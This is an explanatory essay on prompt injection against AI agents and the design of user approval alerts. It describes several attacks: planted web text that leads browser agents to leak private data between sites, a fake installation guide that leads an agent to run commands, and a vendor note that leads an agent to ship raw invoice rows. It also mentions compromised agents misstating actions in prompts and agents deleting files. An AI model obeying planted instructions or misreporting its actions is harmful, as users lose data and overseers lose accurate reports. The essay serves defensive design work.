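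Kolluri and colleagues are more careful about the secrecy labels. They considered letting users release private data in the same general way, but decided against it because whether data should be shared depends on the situation, and a request to approve one particular action captures that better. The same argument seems to apply to instructions in an email.

### Asking before data crosses between websites

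Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, under which a script on a page from one origin can't read data that belongs to another. A page open in one tab therefore can't read the user's bank balance in the next. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme, host name and port number, so http://www.example.com and https://www.example.com are different origins.

A browser agent can get around the rule without running a script, because it can read the bank page, keep the text in its context and later type it into a form on another site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested how often attackers could exploit this. In each test, the agent did a harmless task on a page with private information, then another on a page with planted instructions to reveal that information. The open-source browser BrowserOS, using GPT-5.4, copied private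 shopping data into a GitHub comment in 71 percent of runs and into a Google form in every run. Commercial browser agents also leaked data, although the researchers ran only three tests on them for each pair of sites.

Data can also leak without an attacker. The researchers embedded a page with private information in another site's page, then told the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. The agent included the private information every time. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited two ordinary pages one after the other.

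Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. When the agent produces new text from what it has read, such as a summary or an average, the text inherits the labels of its sources. Just before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops the agent and shows a pop-up that names both origins and has Approve and Deny buttons. Approval covers only that write. The researchers chose to ask the user because people often have good reasons to move data between sites, such as sending their shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord, and the software can't tell these cases from leaks.

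Unlike PFI, SOPGuard lets the agent read the raw text instead of placeholders, so it has to work out which sources each sentence the agent writes came from. Attaching the label of every page visited so far would be safe, but then almost anything the agent wrote on a second site would trigger a pop-up. SOPGuard therefore asks the model which earlier data it used. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of human annotators, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels. GPT-5.4 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten sites.

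Of the remaining errors, an extra label can cause an unnecessary pop-up, while a missing one can let data leave without the user being asked. An attacker can also target this step with planted text meant to make the model attribute everything it is about to write to the current page. Such attacks raised the leak rate only slightly in the tests, but the researchers accept that stronger ones may exist. SOPGuard may therefore fail to ask the user when it should. PFI's fixed checks rule out this failure as long as its sources are labelled correctly.

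SOPGuard protects secrets and doesn't address whether the agent should believe what it reads. If an agent reads the fake installation guide in the browser and runs the commands in a shell, no pop-up appears because the agent hasn't written to a web page. An origin also covers a whole site, so the genuine repository and the fake one have the same label if GitHub hosts both.

Another design for protecting private data can ask the data's owner, who may not be the person using the agent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the software blocks messages to destinations on an untrusted list and allows messages to trusted ones. For other destinations, it can send the owner a consent request. For instance, a patient might have to agree before a clinic's agent shares their diagnosis. If the owner agrees, the destination becomes trusted for those records, so the consent also covers later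 messages.

The designs differ most in how much a single yes releases, and only some of them ask about the installation guide at all:

| System | When the user gets a question | What a yes releases | With the fake installation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI, data alert | Untrusted data is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer | The data, for that use | Appears if the agent passes on a command unread |
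| PFI, trust question | The trusted agent wants to act on untrusted text | The text and everything the agent does because of it | Appears once, before any command runs |
| IsolateGPT | An app needs another app outside the plan | Access to that app | Probably doesn't appear |
| CaMeL | A tool call violates the policy | That call | Appears if the plan passes a command to the shell |
| Prudentia, endorsement | The agent wants to read untrusted data and keep its permissions | The data and everything the agent does because of it | Appears once, before any command runs |
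| SOPGuard | Text from one site is about to go to another | That write | Doesn't appear for shell commands |

A builder might want the system to ask the user twice, once about the guide and again before the agent downloads and runs a script. PFI and Prudentia's own checks can't trigger the second question, because both systems treat approved text as trusted and remove the label that the check depends on. To ask both questions, a system would have to keep the original label and record the user's approval alongside it.

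## What the alert shows and what a user can judge from it

PFI's fixed code alerts the user when it determines that text from the web is about to reach a sensitive tool or become an instruction. The user then decides whether that is acceptable. Kim and colleagues designed the alert to show the text's source, the text itself, where the agent will use it, and whether it will serve as data or as instructions.

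The source entry starts with the tool call that returned the text, such as a web search and its search terms. The tool's developer can add details, such as the site a page came from, a file's owner or its creation date. If the developer adds nothing, the user learns only that the text came from somewhere on the web. Even the site's name isn't enough to judge the installation guide, because the user would also need to see which account owns the repository and know which account is the right one. If the untrusted agent has read several pages to answer one query, the entry lists them all, which makes it vaguer.

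Showing the raw text helps when the content itself looks wrong. In Kim and colleagues' example of the emailed news summary, the user sees a phishing link and refuses to send it. Installation steps offer fewer clues, because a line that downloads and runs a script shows the script's address but not its contents.

The entry showing where the text will go is the easiest for a non-expert to use. A user who sees "the body of an email to Alice" can check it against what they remember asking the agent to do.

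The last entry shows whether the text is used as what Kim and colleagues call data flow or control flow. Most users wouldn't understand these terms, yet this entry determines how much they allow by approving. A sentence from the guide approved as data might end up in an email, while one approved as control flow directs an agent that has all the user's permissions. An alert should therefore explain the difference in plain words, for example "The agent will do what this text says."

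Kim and colleagues concede that, even with these details, users may lack the expertise to decide or may approve blindly for convenience.

### Four judgements in one answer

A user who says yes to the trust question is judging all at once that the source is who it seems to be, that the content is true, that the action matches the request, and that the action's effects are acceptable.

Users can best judge whether the action matches the request, because they made the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't align with the task, and 63.6 percent said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete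 the C drive, the main drive on most Windows computers.

But comparing the action with the request offers little protection against data injection, because an attack like the fake installation guide stays within what the user asked for.

To judge the source, a user mostly needs to be familiar with it or have a way to check it. A user may know better than any software whether a colleague would send a certain email, and can phone to ask. They have no such advantage with the publisher of a program they have never used. A non-expert can still compare the publisher's account with the one linked from the program's official website, if they have a reliable way to find that website.

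A user usually needs outside evidence to judge whether the content is true, and technical knowledge to judge what the action will do. Sometimes even technical knowledge isn't enough. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6 percent of the practitioners had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

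In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents and found that technical experts were often easier to deceive. The experts tended to trust the agent's process and pay less attention to the content it produced.

Only 47.7 percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 25.2 percent said they focused on the command or title. The respondents work with software, and ordinary users may well read less. An alert's title should therefore state the action in words that the user can compare with their request.

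### False content without an instruction

Software can search retrieved text for planted commands, but a false claim can mislead an agent without containing one. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two advertisements for £100 tickets that an agent might find while looking for cheap flights. One contains an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which a filter could recognise. The other contains only a claim that buyers will get 90 percent of the price back after three days, and the agent would be right to act on that claim if it were true.

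Schlichtkrull argues that wording alone generally can't show whether such a claim is true, especially since language models can write convincing text in any style. A user who reads the raw text in an alert has the same problem, because they can't tell from the wording of the refund offer whether the seller will pay.

To test how easily such content gets through, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios about finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products. In each, a language model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for the user. The 19 models included between 61.7 and 98.3 percent of the documents. They included documents about fake charities most often, at an average of 99.5 percent.

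He then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90.0 percent to 45.0 percent with the refutation, 25.0 percent with the note, and 6.7 percent with both. The note reduced the rate more than the refutation did for all 19 models.

This suggests that an alert should include independent information about the publisher, which may help more than a longer extract from the page. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested models from 2024 and 2025, not people. All 60 documents were misleading, so the results don't show how often the same notes would have made the models reject honest documents. The notes were also correct by design, but Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60 to 65 percent of real-world claims. An alert that relied on one of these systems would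 sometimes mislead the user.

### Commands that hide their effects

Even a user who trusts the source may not be able to predict what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping an entire drive, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

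The researchers identified the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear. Some reports fall into both groups.

One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Another prompt, from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, made a simple change hard to read. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, replaced the word and searched for the result. The commands changed only that word, and the prompt could have shown the change directly.

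Public reports overrepresent things that went wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often unclear prompts cause harm. They do show that better wording would not have helped users who had already turned the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues argue that unclear wording and disabled prompts are connected, because frequent prompts that users can't interpret push them towards allowing everything.

YoloFS, a proposed system, shows the user a command's actual effects instead of predicting them. The command runs without changing the real files, and the user later sees which files it created, changed or deleted before deciding whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so when a command tries to open a protected file, YoloFS names the file and asks the user first.

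For the fake installation guide, the list of changes might include a new entry in "authorized_keys", a file that determines who can log in to the machine remotely. An expert would recognise a break-in, but a non-expert would see an unfamiliar file name among perhaps dozens, so even a complete list of effects needs a plain-language explanation.

### Stating the consequence of an action

An action can also look harmless when the problem arose several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt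 gives the user no reason to refuse.

The researchers' interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

- It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so that they don't have to remember it.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record that the agent can't alter.
- It combines the pending action and the relevant history in one statement of the consequence.
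- It links that statement to the recorded events behind it and shows any gaps in the evidence.

In the statement about report.csv, the user reads that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The software works out what will happen but doesn't call it a violation. The user compares the planned action with what they asked for.

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

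| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the drop in harmful approvals came from giving people more facts. The ledger's additional benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People using the ledger also answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7 against 76.7 percent), though that difference is uncertain too. When the violation depended on several linked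 steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

The better interfaces had drawbacks. Decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with a short description, participants found the work more demanding, and they refused more harmless requests. People in ordinary use would also see far fewer attacks than the participants did, so they might read less carefully.

The participants saw correct statements, but a real system has to work them out itself. In a separate test, the monitoring software identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. If it misses a violation, the user gets a clear summary that doesn't mention it. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

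The invoice example also depends on a restriction that the user stated. The user stated none in the installation guide example, so the ledger could show that the agent is about to download and run a script, but not whether the publisher is genuine.

### Why trusted code should write the prompt

All this assumes that the prompt describes the real action. If the agent writes the prompt, a compromised agent can misstate what it is about to do. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, therefore requires a program outside the agent's control to intercept the tool call and write the prompt from it. The agent must not be able to alter or answer the prompt, and the approval must apply only to that exact call, so the agent needs a new approval if it later changes the recipient or the command.

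In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out that European regulations already set similar rules for payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the authentication code. Their own design generates the approval card from the tool call and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The user can still read the agent's stated reasons for acting without mistaking them for verified information.

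Most people understand an amount and a payee, but a shell command needs interpretation. Weng's program recognises some dangerous patterns, such as running code from the internet, and marks anything it can't analyse as uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe. It marked 87.0 percent of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable, mostly because its list of known tools was short. If most harmless commands carry the same warning, users have little reason to take it seriously.

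Weng aims only for an accurate display and did not test it with people, so it is still unclear whether users understand it. Kodathala and colleagues compared several displays. In one test, language models caught 98 percent of attacks when shown cards written by trusted code, up from 30 percent. But all the reviewers were language models or simulated people, and Kodathala and colleagues make no claim about how often real people catch attacks.

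PFI meets the requirement for the text it asks about, because its fixed code takes the source and content from its own records. The user reads the exact text that the trusted agent will receive. That text is the untrusted agent's extract from the README and may differ from the page itself, so opening the page isn't a substitute for reading the extract.

### A better alert for the installation guide

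Suppose the program is called PhotoSort. An alert that simply listed PFI's entries might look like this:

> **Unsafe control flow detected**
>
> Source: WebSearch, "PhotoSort installation guide"
>
> Content: [five lines of commands]
>
> Destination: agent context
>
> Do you fully trust this data? Yes / No

Everything in it is accurate, but a non-expert would learn little except that something is "unsafe", during a task they had requested themselves. A better version could say:

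> **Let the agent install PhotoSort using steps from an unconfirmed publisher?**
>
> You asked: "Find the installation guide for PhotoSort and follow it."
>
> The steps come from the GitHub account "photosort-team", created 12 days ago. We could not confirm that this account belongs to PhotoSort's makers.
>
> Step 3 downloads a program from a different site and runs it. We have not checked what that program does. It could read, change or delete any file that you can.
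>
> If you agree, the agent will carry out all five steps without asking again.
>
> Show the steps / Check the publisher / Install in an isolated environment / Don't install / Follow the steps

The alert's title now describes an action instead of asking about trust, and the user's own words appear directly below it. The alert separates what the software has confirmed from what it couldn't, and explains how much one approval covers. The account's age is a useful hint here, but an older account would prove little, since an attacker can set one up well in advance.

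The user should be able to check the publisher by clicking one button. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and make checking easy. The button could open a software catalogue whose operators verify publishers, or show the repository address registered there. It shouldn't simply ask the agent to search again, because the first search found the fake repository.

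Trusted code can fill in the request, the account and its creation date without interpreting anything. Describing step 3 is harder. A program such as Weng's can recognise an ordinary download command by its pattern, but if the guide contains a sentence such as "get the installer from our partner site and open it", a language model would have to interpret text the attacker wrote. The alert should then label the description as a model's interpretation and show the original text beside it.

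Even with this alert, the user can't tell what the downloaded program does, and an expert who read it might find that it downloads something else. The server could also deliver a different file after someone has checked the first one, unless the system saves a copy and ties the approval to it. And if an attacker had taken over the real makers' account, the publisher check would succeed even though the steps were malicious.

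For a small hobby project, the publisher check may find nothing. A genuine guide and a fake one would then produce the same alert, and the user would have no good basis for choosing an answer. They could still limit any damage by installing the program in an isolated environment with no access to their files or accounts.

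## What earlier security warnings showed about users' judgement

Nobody has tested the PhotoSort alert on users, but browsers, phones and hospital software have interrupted people with similar questions for about two decades. Some studies have found that users click through more than 90 percent of warnings, and security professionals often claim this is true of warnings in general. For browsers, though, figures that high come mostly from laboratory studies, and from designs that browser makers have since replaced.

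### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks a certificate that should prove the site's identity. If the check fails, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has made a mistake, such as letting the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish the two, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide.

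In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) had 100 people look up information on websites and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. On their bank's site, 90 percent of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning, as did 55 percent of those using Firefox 3. On a university library's site, where less was at stake, the rates were 95 percent for Firefox 2, 100 percent for Internet Explorer 7 and 60 percent for Firefox 3.

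People in a laboratory have reasons to click through a warning that they don't have at home. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 46 percent of their participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an older study by Schechter and colleagues, 53 percent of 57 people clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did so.

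### What users did with real warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured behaviour outside the laboratory. They added code to Firefox and Chrome that recorded whether users who had agreed to share usage statistics left the page or continued after a warning. In about two months of 2013, they recorded responses to 25.4 million warnings. These included certificate warnings and the full-page alerts that both browsers show for sites on Google's list of pages that spread malware or steal passwords. The clickthrough rate is the share of warnings after which the user continued to the page.

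| Warning | Clickthrough rate, Firefox | Clickthrough rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

None of these rates is close to 90 percent, and users turned back from most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warning. Chrome users ignored that warning most often when the browser didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, and even then they ignored it 81.8 percent of the time.

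Clicking through a warning isn't always a mistake. Google's list contains very few harmless sites, so almost everybody who continued past a malware warning took a real risk. But a user who continues to a familiar site with an expired certificate is probably right to do so. Akhawe and Felt couldn't separate real attacks from false alarms, so the 70.2 percent clickthrough rate doesn't show how often people judged badly.

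Part of the gap between the two certificate rates comes from how the browsers worked. By default, Firefox stored a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. If somebody turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record a clickthrough rate of 50 percent and Chrome 90 percent for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked users from bypassing certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. The Firefox figure is less certain because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people who were testing early versions.

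The same questions apply to an approval rate for an agent. A product that stores "always allow" answers removes many easy approvals from the count, so its rate can fall even if its users are no more careful.

The data also shows that many people read little of the warnings. Of the users who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds. Users clicked the "Help me understand" button in 1.6 percent of cases, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Still, some people did think about their choice. When Firefox offered to remember an exception, users unticked the box in 21.3 percent of cases, presumably because they wanted to visit the site once without trusting it permanently.

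Technical skill didn't seem to make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. Linux gives no special protection against phishing, so its users may have been more confident. But the operating system is only a rough indicator of skill, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning.

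### Safe defaults, extra clicks and rarity

Google then tried to improve the certificate warning that so many people ignored. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) wanted users to understand the risk or, failing that, to stay away from the site. They replaced technical terms with one short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind another link, labelled "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, because the warning's appearance steers users towards the safe choice even if they don't read the text.

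In a month-long experiment with early versions of Chrome, 30.9 percent of users turned back at the old warning. The new text raised this to only 32.1 percent in the old layout, but to 58.3 percent in the new one. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37 to 62 percent. It was still 61 percent several months later, so the improvement was not just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

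People understood the new warning only slightly better than the old one. In a separate survey, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. They offered two answers, so random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. With the new text, 49.2 percent correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, up from 37.7 percent with the old text.

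So a safe default can change what people do without improving their judgement. This is useful when the designer knows which answer is safer, as with certificate warnings, where turning back rarely does lasting harm. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the extra people who turned back had avoided an attack and how many had only lost access to a harmless site.

The evidence on whether extra steps make people heed a warning is mixed. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues cite earlier work in which additional steps raised the share of people who turned back by 2 to 15 percent, depending on the step. But Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took only one, and people bypassed Chrome's more often. Of the users who made the first two clicks needed to bypass Firefox's certificate warning, 84 percent also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people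 decide when they first see the warning and rarely change their minds during later clicks. An extra step may persuade someone who is undecided, but asking "Are you sure?" twice probably adds little. Too many steps can also drive people away. Some of Sunshine and colleagues' participants asked to switch browsers because they couldn't work out how to get past the Firefox warning.

The rarity of the warnings probably helped too, although none of these experiments isolates its effect. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which may be why the redesign kept working. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than the rarer ones. This fits alert fatigue, but they offer another explanation, which is that an expired certificate surprises people because the site worked before, whereas a site with an unrecognised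 issuer triggers the warning on every visit.

### Permissions shown before installing an app

An early version of Android showed users a question much closer to the one about PhotoSort. After the user pressed "Download", the phone listed what the app would be able to do, such as send text messages or read contacts. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. By then the user had already decided they wanted the app, as with the installation guide.

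Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and 42 percent of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed. The survey group also answered multiple-choice questions about what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only 3 percent got all three right. The questions were hard, since they covered details such as whether an app that may read a calendar may also change it.

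The list of permissions helped a minority. A fifth of the people in the laboratory could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. The same share knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt, Ha and colleagues suggest that such people could protect other users by writing reviews. An agent's alert could similarly show what knowledgeable users have reported about a publisher, provided that an attacker can't easily fake the reports.

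### Attention fades with repetition

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) studied it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes their main result, a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual centres after only the second exposure to a warning. In another imaging study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues also found habituation to pictures of ordinary software, but it was more severe for security warnings. They conclude that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

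In tests, people kept responding for longer to a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time, than to one that stays the same. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that this advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment. The imaging research found that attention partly recovered between workdays, when people had a break from the warnings.

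These experiments were small; a related study, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, scanned 25 people. A weaker response in the visual centres doesn't prove that somebody will decide badly, since people can process a familiar picture quickly and still answer correctly. Field data therefore matters more for the design of alerts. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) describes a study by Vance, Anderson and Jenkins that combined brain scans and eye tracking with a field study. Slight changes to the warnings' appearance led people to pay attention to and follow them 20 percent more of the time.

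Varying the look of an agent's alert might therefore keep users reading it. But it wouldn't tell them who owns the account "photosort-team", and an alert that looks different each time may be easier for an attacker to imitate.

Hospitals provide a harder test of whether expertise prevents alert fatigue. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts. The top of this range supports the claim about 90 percent, even among trained people with a patient's health at stake. But the review also concludes that overriding may often be justified, for example when a doctor already knows about the combination and is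 monitoring the patient for it. The reviewers recommend improving the software, because unclear or rarely relevant alerts make doctors more likely to miss an important one.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who reject security advice may be making a sensible economic choice. The advice protects against a possible loss, but everyone who follows it spends time on it every day, including the large majority who would never have become victims. He gives the example of an attack that hits 1 percent of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that requires more than about one second a day takes more time than it could save, even if it prevents every attack.

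The same calculation works for installation guides. Suppose again that one guide in a thousand is fake, that recovering from the malware takes 20 hours, and that checking the publisher takes two minutes. The expected loss from an unchecked guide is 1,200 minutes divided by 1,000, or 1.2 minutes, so skipping the check saves time on average, even if the check would catch every fake. If a button in the alert cuts the check to ten seconds, checking becomes worthwhile if it catches at least about one fake in seven.

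The result depends largely on the size of the loss. If the attacker also empties a bank account or steals a company's customer records, the harm might equal 100 hours of work. The expected loss is then six minutes, and even the two-minute check is worthwhile if it catches more than a third of the fakes. Some people also have far more to lose than the average user. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues point out that continuing past a certificate warning can lead to imprisonment for dissidents, for example. They mention Syrian users who saw such warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook.

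Another reply is that users don't suffer all the harm they cause. Malware on one employee's machine can spread to colleagues, who never had a chance to refuse. The attack rate also depends on how careful users are. If nobody checked publishers, fake guides would become more profitable and attackers would probably publish more of them.

These replies weaken the conclusion that ignoring advice is harmless, but not the point about the effort of following it. The field data fits that point quite well. People mostly obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always correct, and more often ignored certificate warnings, which were often false alarms. The warnings also differed in appearance, so accuracy may not be the only cause. Akhawe and Felt quote Herley as an example of pessimism about users, but his argument implies that designers can help by making the check quicker and the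 warnings more accurate.

### How Microsoft stopped asking about macros

Sometimes it is better to stop asking the user. Macros are small programs stored inside Word, Excel and other Office documents. Companies use them to automate routine work, and attackers have long used them to install malware. For years, when someone opened a document from the internet that contained macros, Office kept the macros switched off and showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button. This effectively asked users whether they trusted the document, and attackers learned to tell them how to respond. A fake invoice might contain a blurred image and a note saying that the reader had to click the button to see the text.

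In February 2022, Microsoft announced in *Helping users stay safe* that Office on Windows would block macros in files from the internet by default. The new red warning bar has no button to enable them, only a link to an explanation. Office recognises these files by the "Mark of the Web", a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments and that stays with the file as a simple record of its provenance. Users who need a macro can still unblock the file in its properties, and administrators can make exceptions. Microsoft started with preview users in April, paused the change in July after feedback from customers, and resumed it later that month.

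The security company Proofpoint (2022) reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Most users didn't yet have the new default, which removed the question, so attackers seem to have changed their methods in anticipation. Microsoft also restricted an older type of Excel macro during this period, which may explain part of the fall. Many attackers switched to other file types, including disk images, whose contents didn't always inherit the label.

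Microsoft could block these macros because most people rarely need one from a stranger. An agent that refused all content from strangers couldn't search the web. But a builder could block a narrower action, such as running a downloaded script outside an isolated environment, and leave a slower route for users who need it.

### What should carry over to agents

Because the findings on attention concern how people react to any repeated interruption, they should apply to AI agents' alerts too. Users will probably stop looking closely at an alert that keeps appearing in the same form. Few will open a link for details, so the publisher's name and what happens if the user says yes belong in the main text of the alert. Visual emphasis will probably affect answers more than wording does.

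Agent alerts may not match the better browser results, because users would see them much more often. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task in the AgentDojo tests, so someone who gave it ten such tasks a day would see about 450 alerts a month. Most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month. The redesigned warning kept its effect at that frequency, but nobody knows whether it would at several hundred a month.

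The alerts also differ in accuracy, since certificate warnings are often false alarms and malware warnings rarely are. PFI's trust question is more like a certificate warning, because most of the guides it would stop are harmless.

A safe default is harder to design as well. Someone who turns back from a suspicious website can often find the information elsewhere, but a user who refuses the installation guide stops work they asked for. An alert that pushes everyone towards "no" would block the genuine guides along with the few fakes. Users might then turn the alerts off, as some people in the browser studies wanted to switch browsers. The isolated installation offered in the PhotoSort alert would be a better default, because it lets the task continue.

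Users know what they asked an agent to do, which gives them an advantage against some prompt injections. They had no such advantage with certificate warnings. Experiments with agent prompts can test this advantage directly, but participants may also feel safe and want to finish the task, especially if the accounts and files aren't their own.

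## How often users refuse a harmful request from an agent

Anthropic tested how carefully people check an agent's requests by having 1,053 people do coding work and slipping one dangerous command into each session. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results and explains why an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place, now handles most approvals by default.

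### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared it with the automated reviewer's decision on the same command.

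The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate (the share of harmful requests a reviewer refuses) of 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. With this many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points in either direction, so any serious doubt about it would have to concern the study's design.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the earlier findings on habituation. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when the command would appear. If it appeared after a fixed time, people who approve quickly would have seen more prompts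 by then, so the late group would include more quick approvers.

Testing each person on a single command also can't show how carefulness varies from person to person. One tester in seven might read every prompt while the others read none, or everyone might read about one prompt in seven. An employer could give risky work to the careful people in the first case, but in the second nobody would be reliable. If the fall during a session is real, it suggests that attention fades even in people who start out careful.

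### What the testers would add to the automated reviewer

Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining figures:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

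If a system ran a command only when both the tester and the automated reviewer accepted it, it would stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, and let 110 through. Adding a human to every decision would raise the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The gain is small partly because the testers and the software reviewer missed many of the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6 percent) of the 116 commands that the software reviewer allowed, but they refused only 6.

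The calculation uses answers from people who had to respond to every prompt. People who saw only the few commands the software flagged as doubtful might do better because they would have more time for each, or worse if they assumed the software had already caught anything dangerous.

### From paid testers to people's own projects

The testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent may underestimate how careful people are with their own code, because the testers had a job to finish and none of their own files to lose. In the browser study by Schechter and colleagues, people who used their own passwords clicked through a bank's warning less often than the participants as a whole. The automated reviewer still caught far more than the testers did. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' rate, it would reach only 41 percent.

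Other features of the design should have made the command easier to catch. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the command may have been unrelated to the work around it, whereas a command from a fake installation guide looks like part of the installation.

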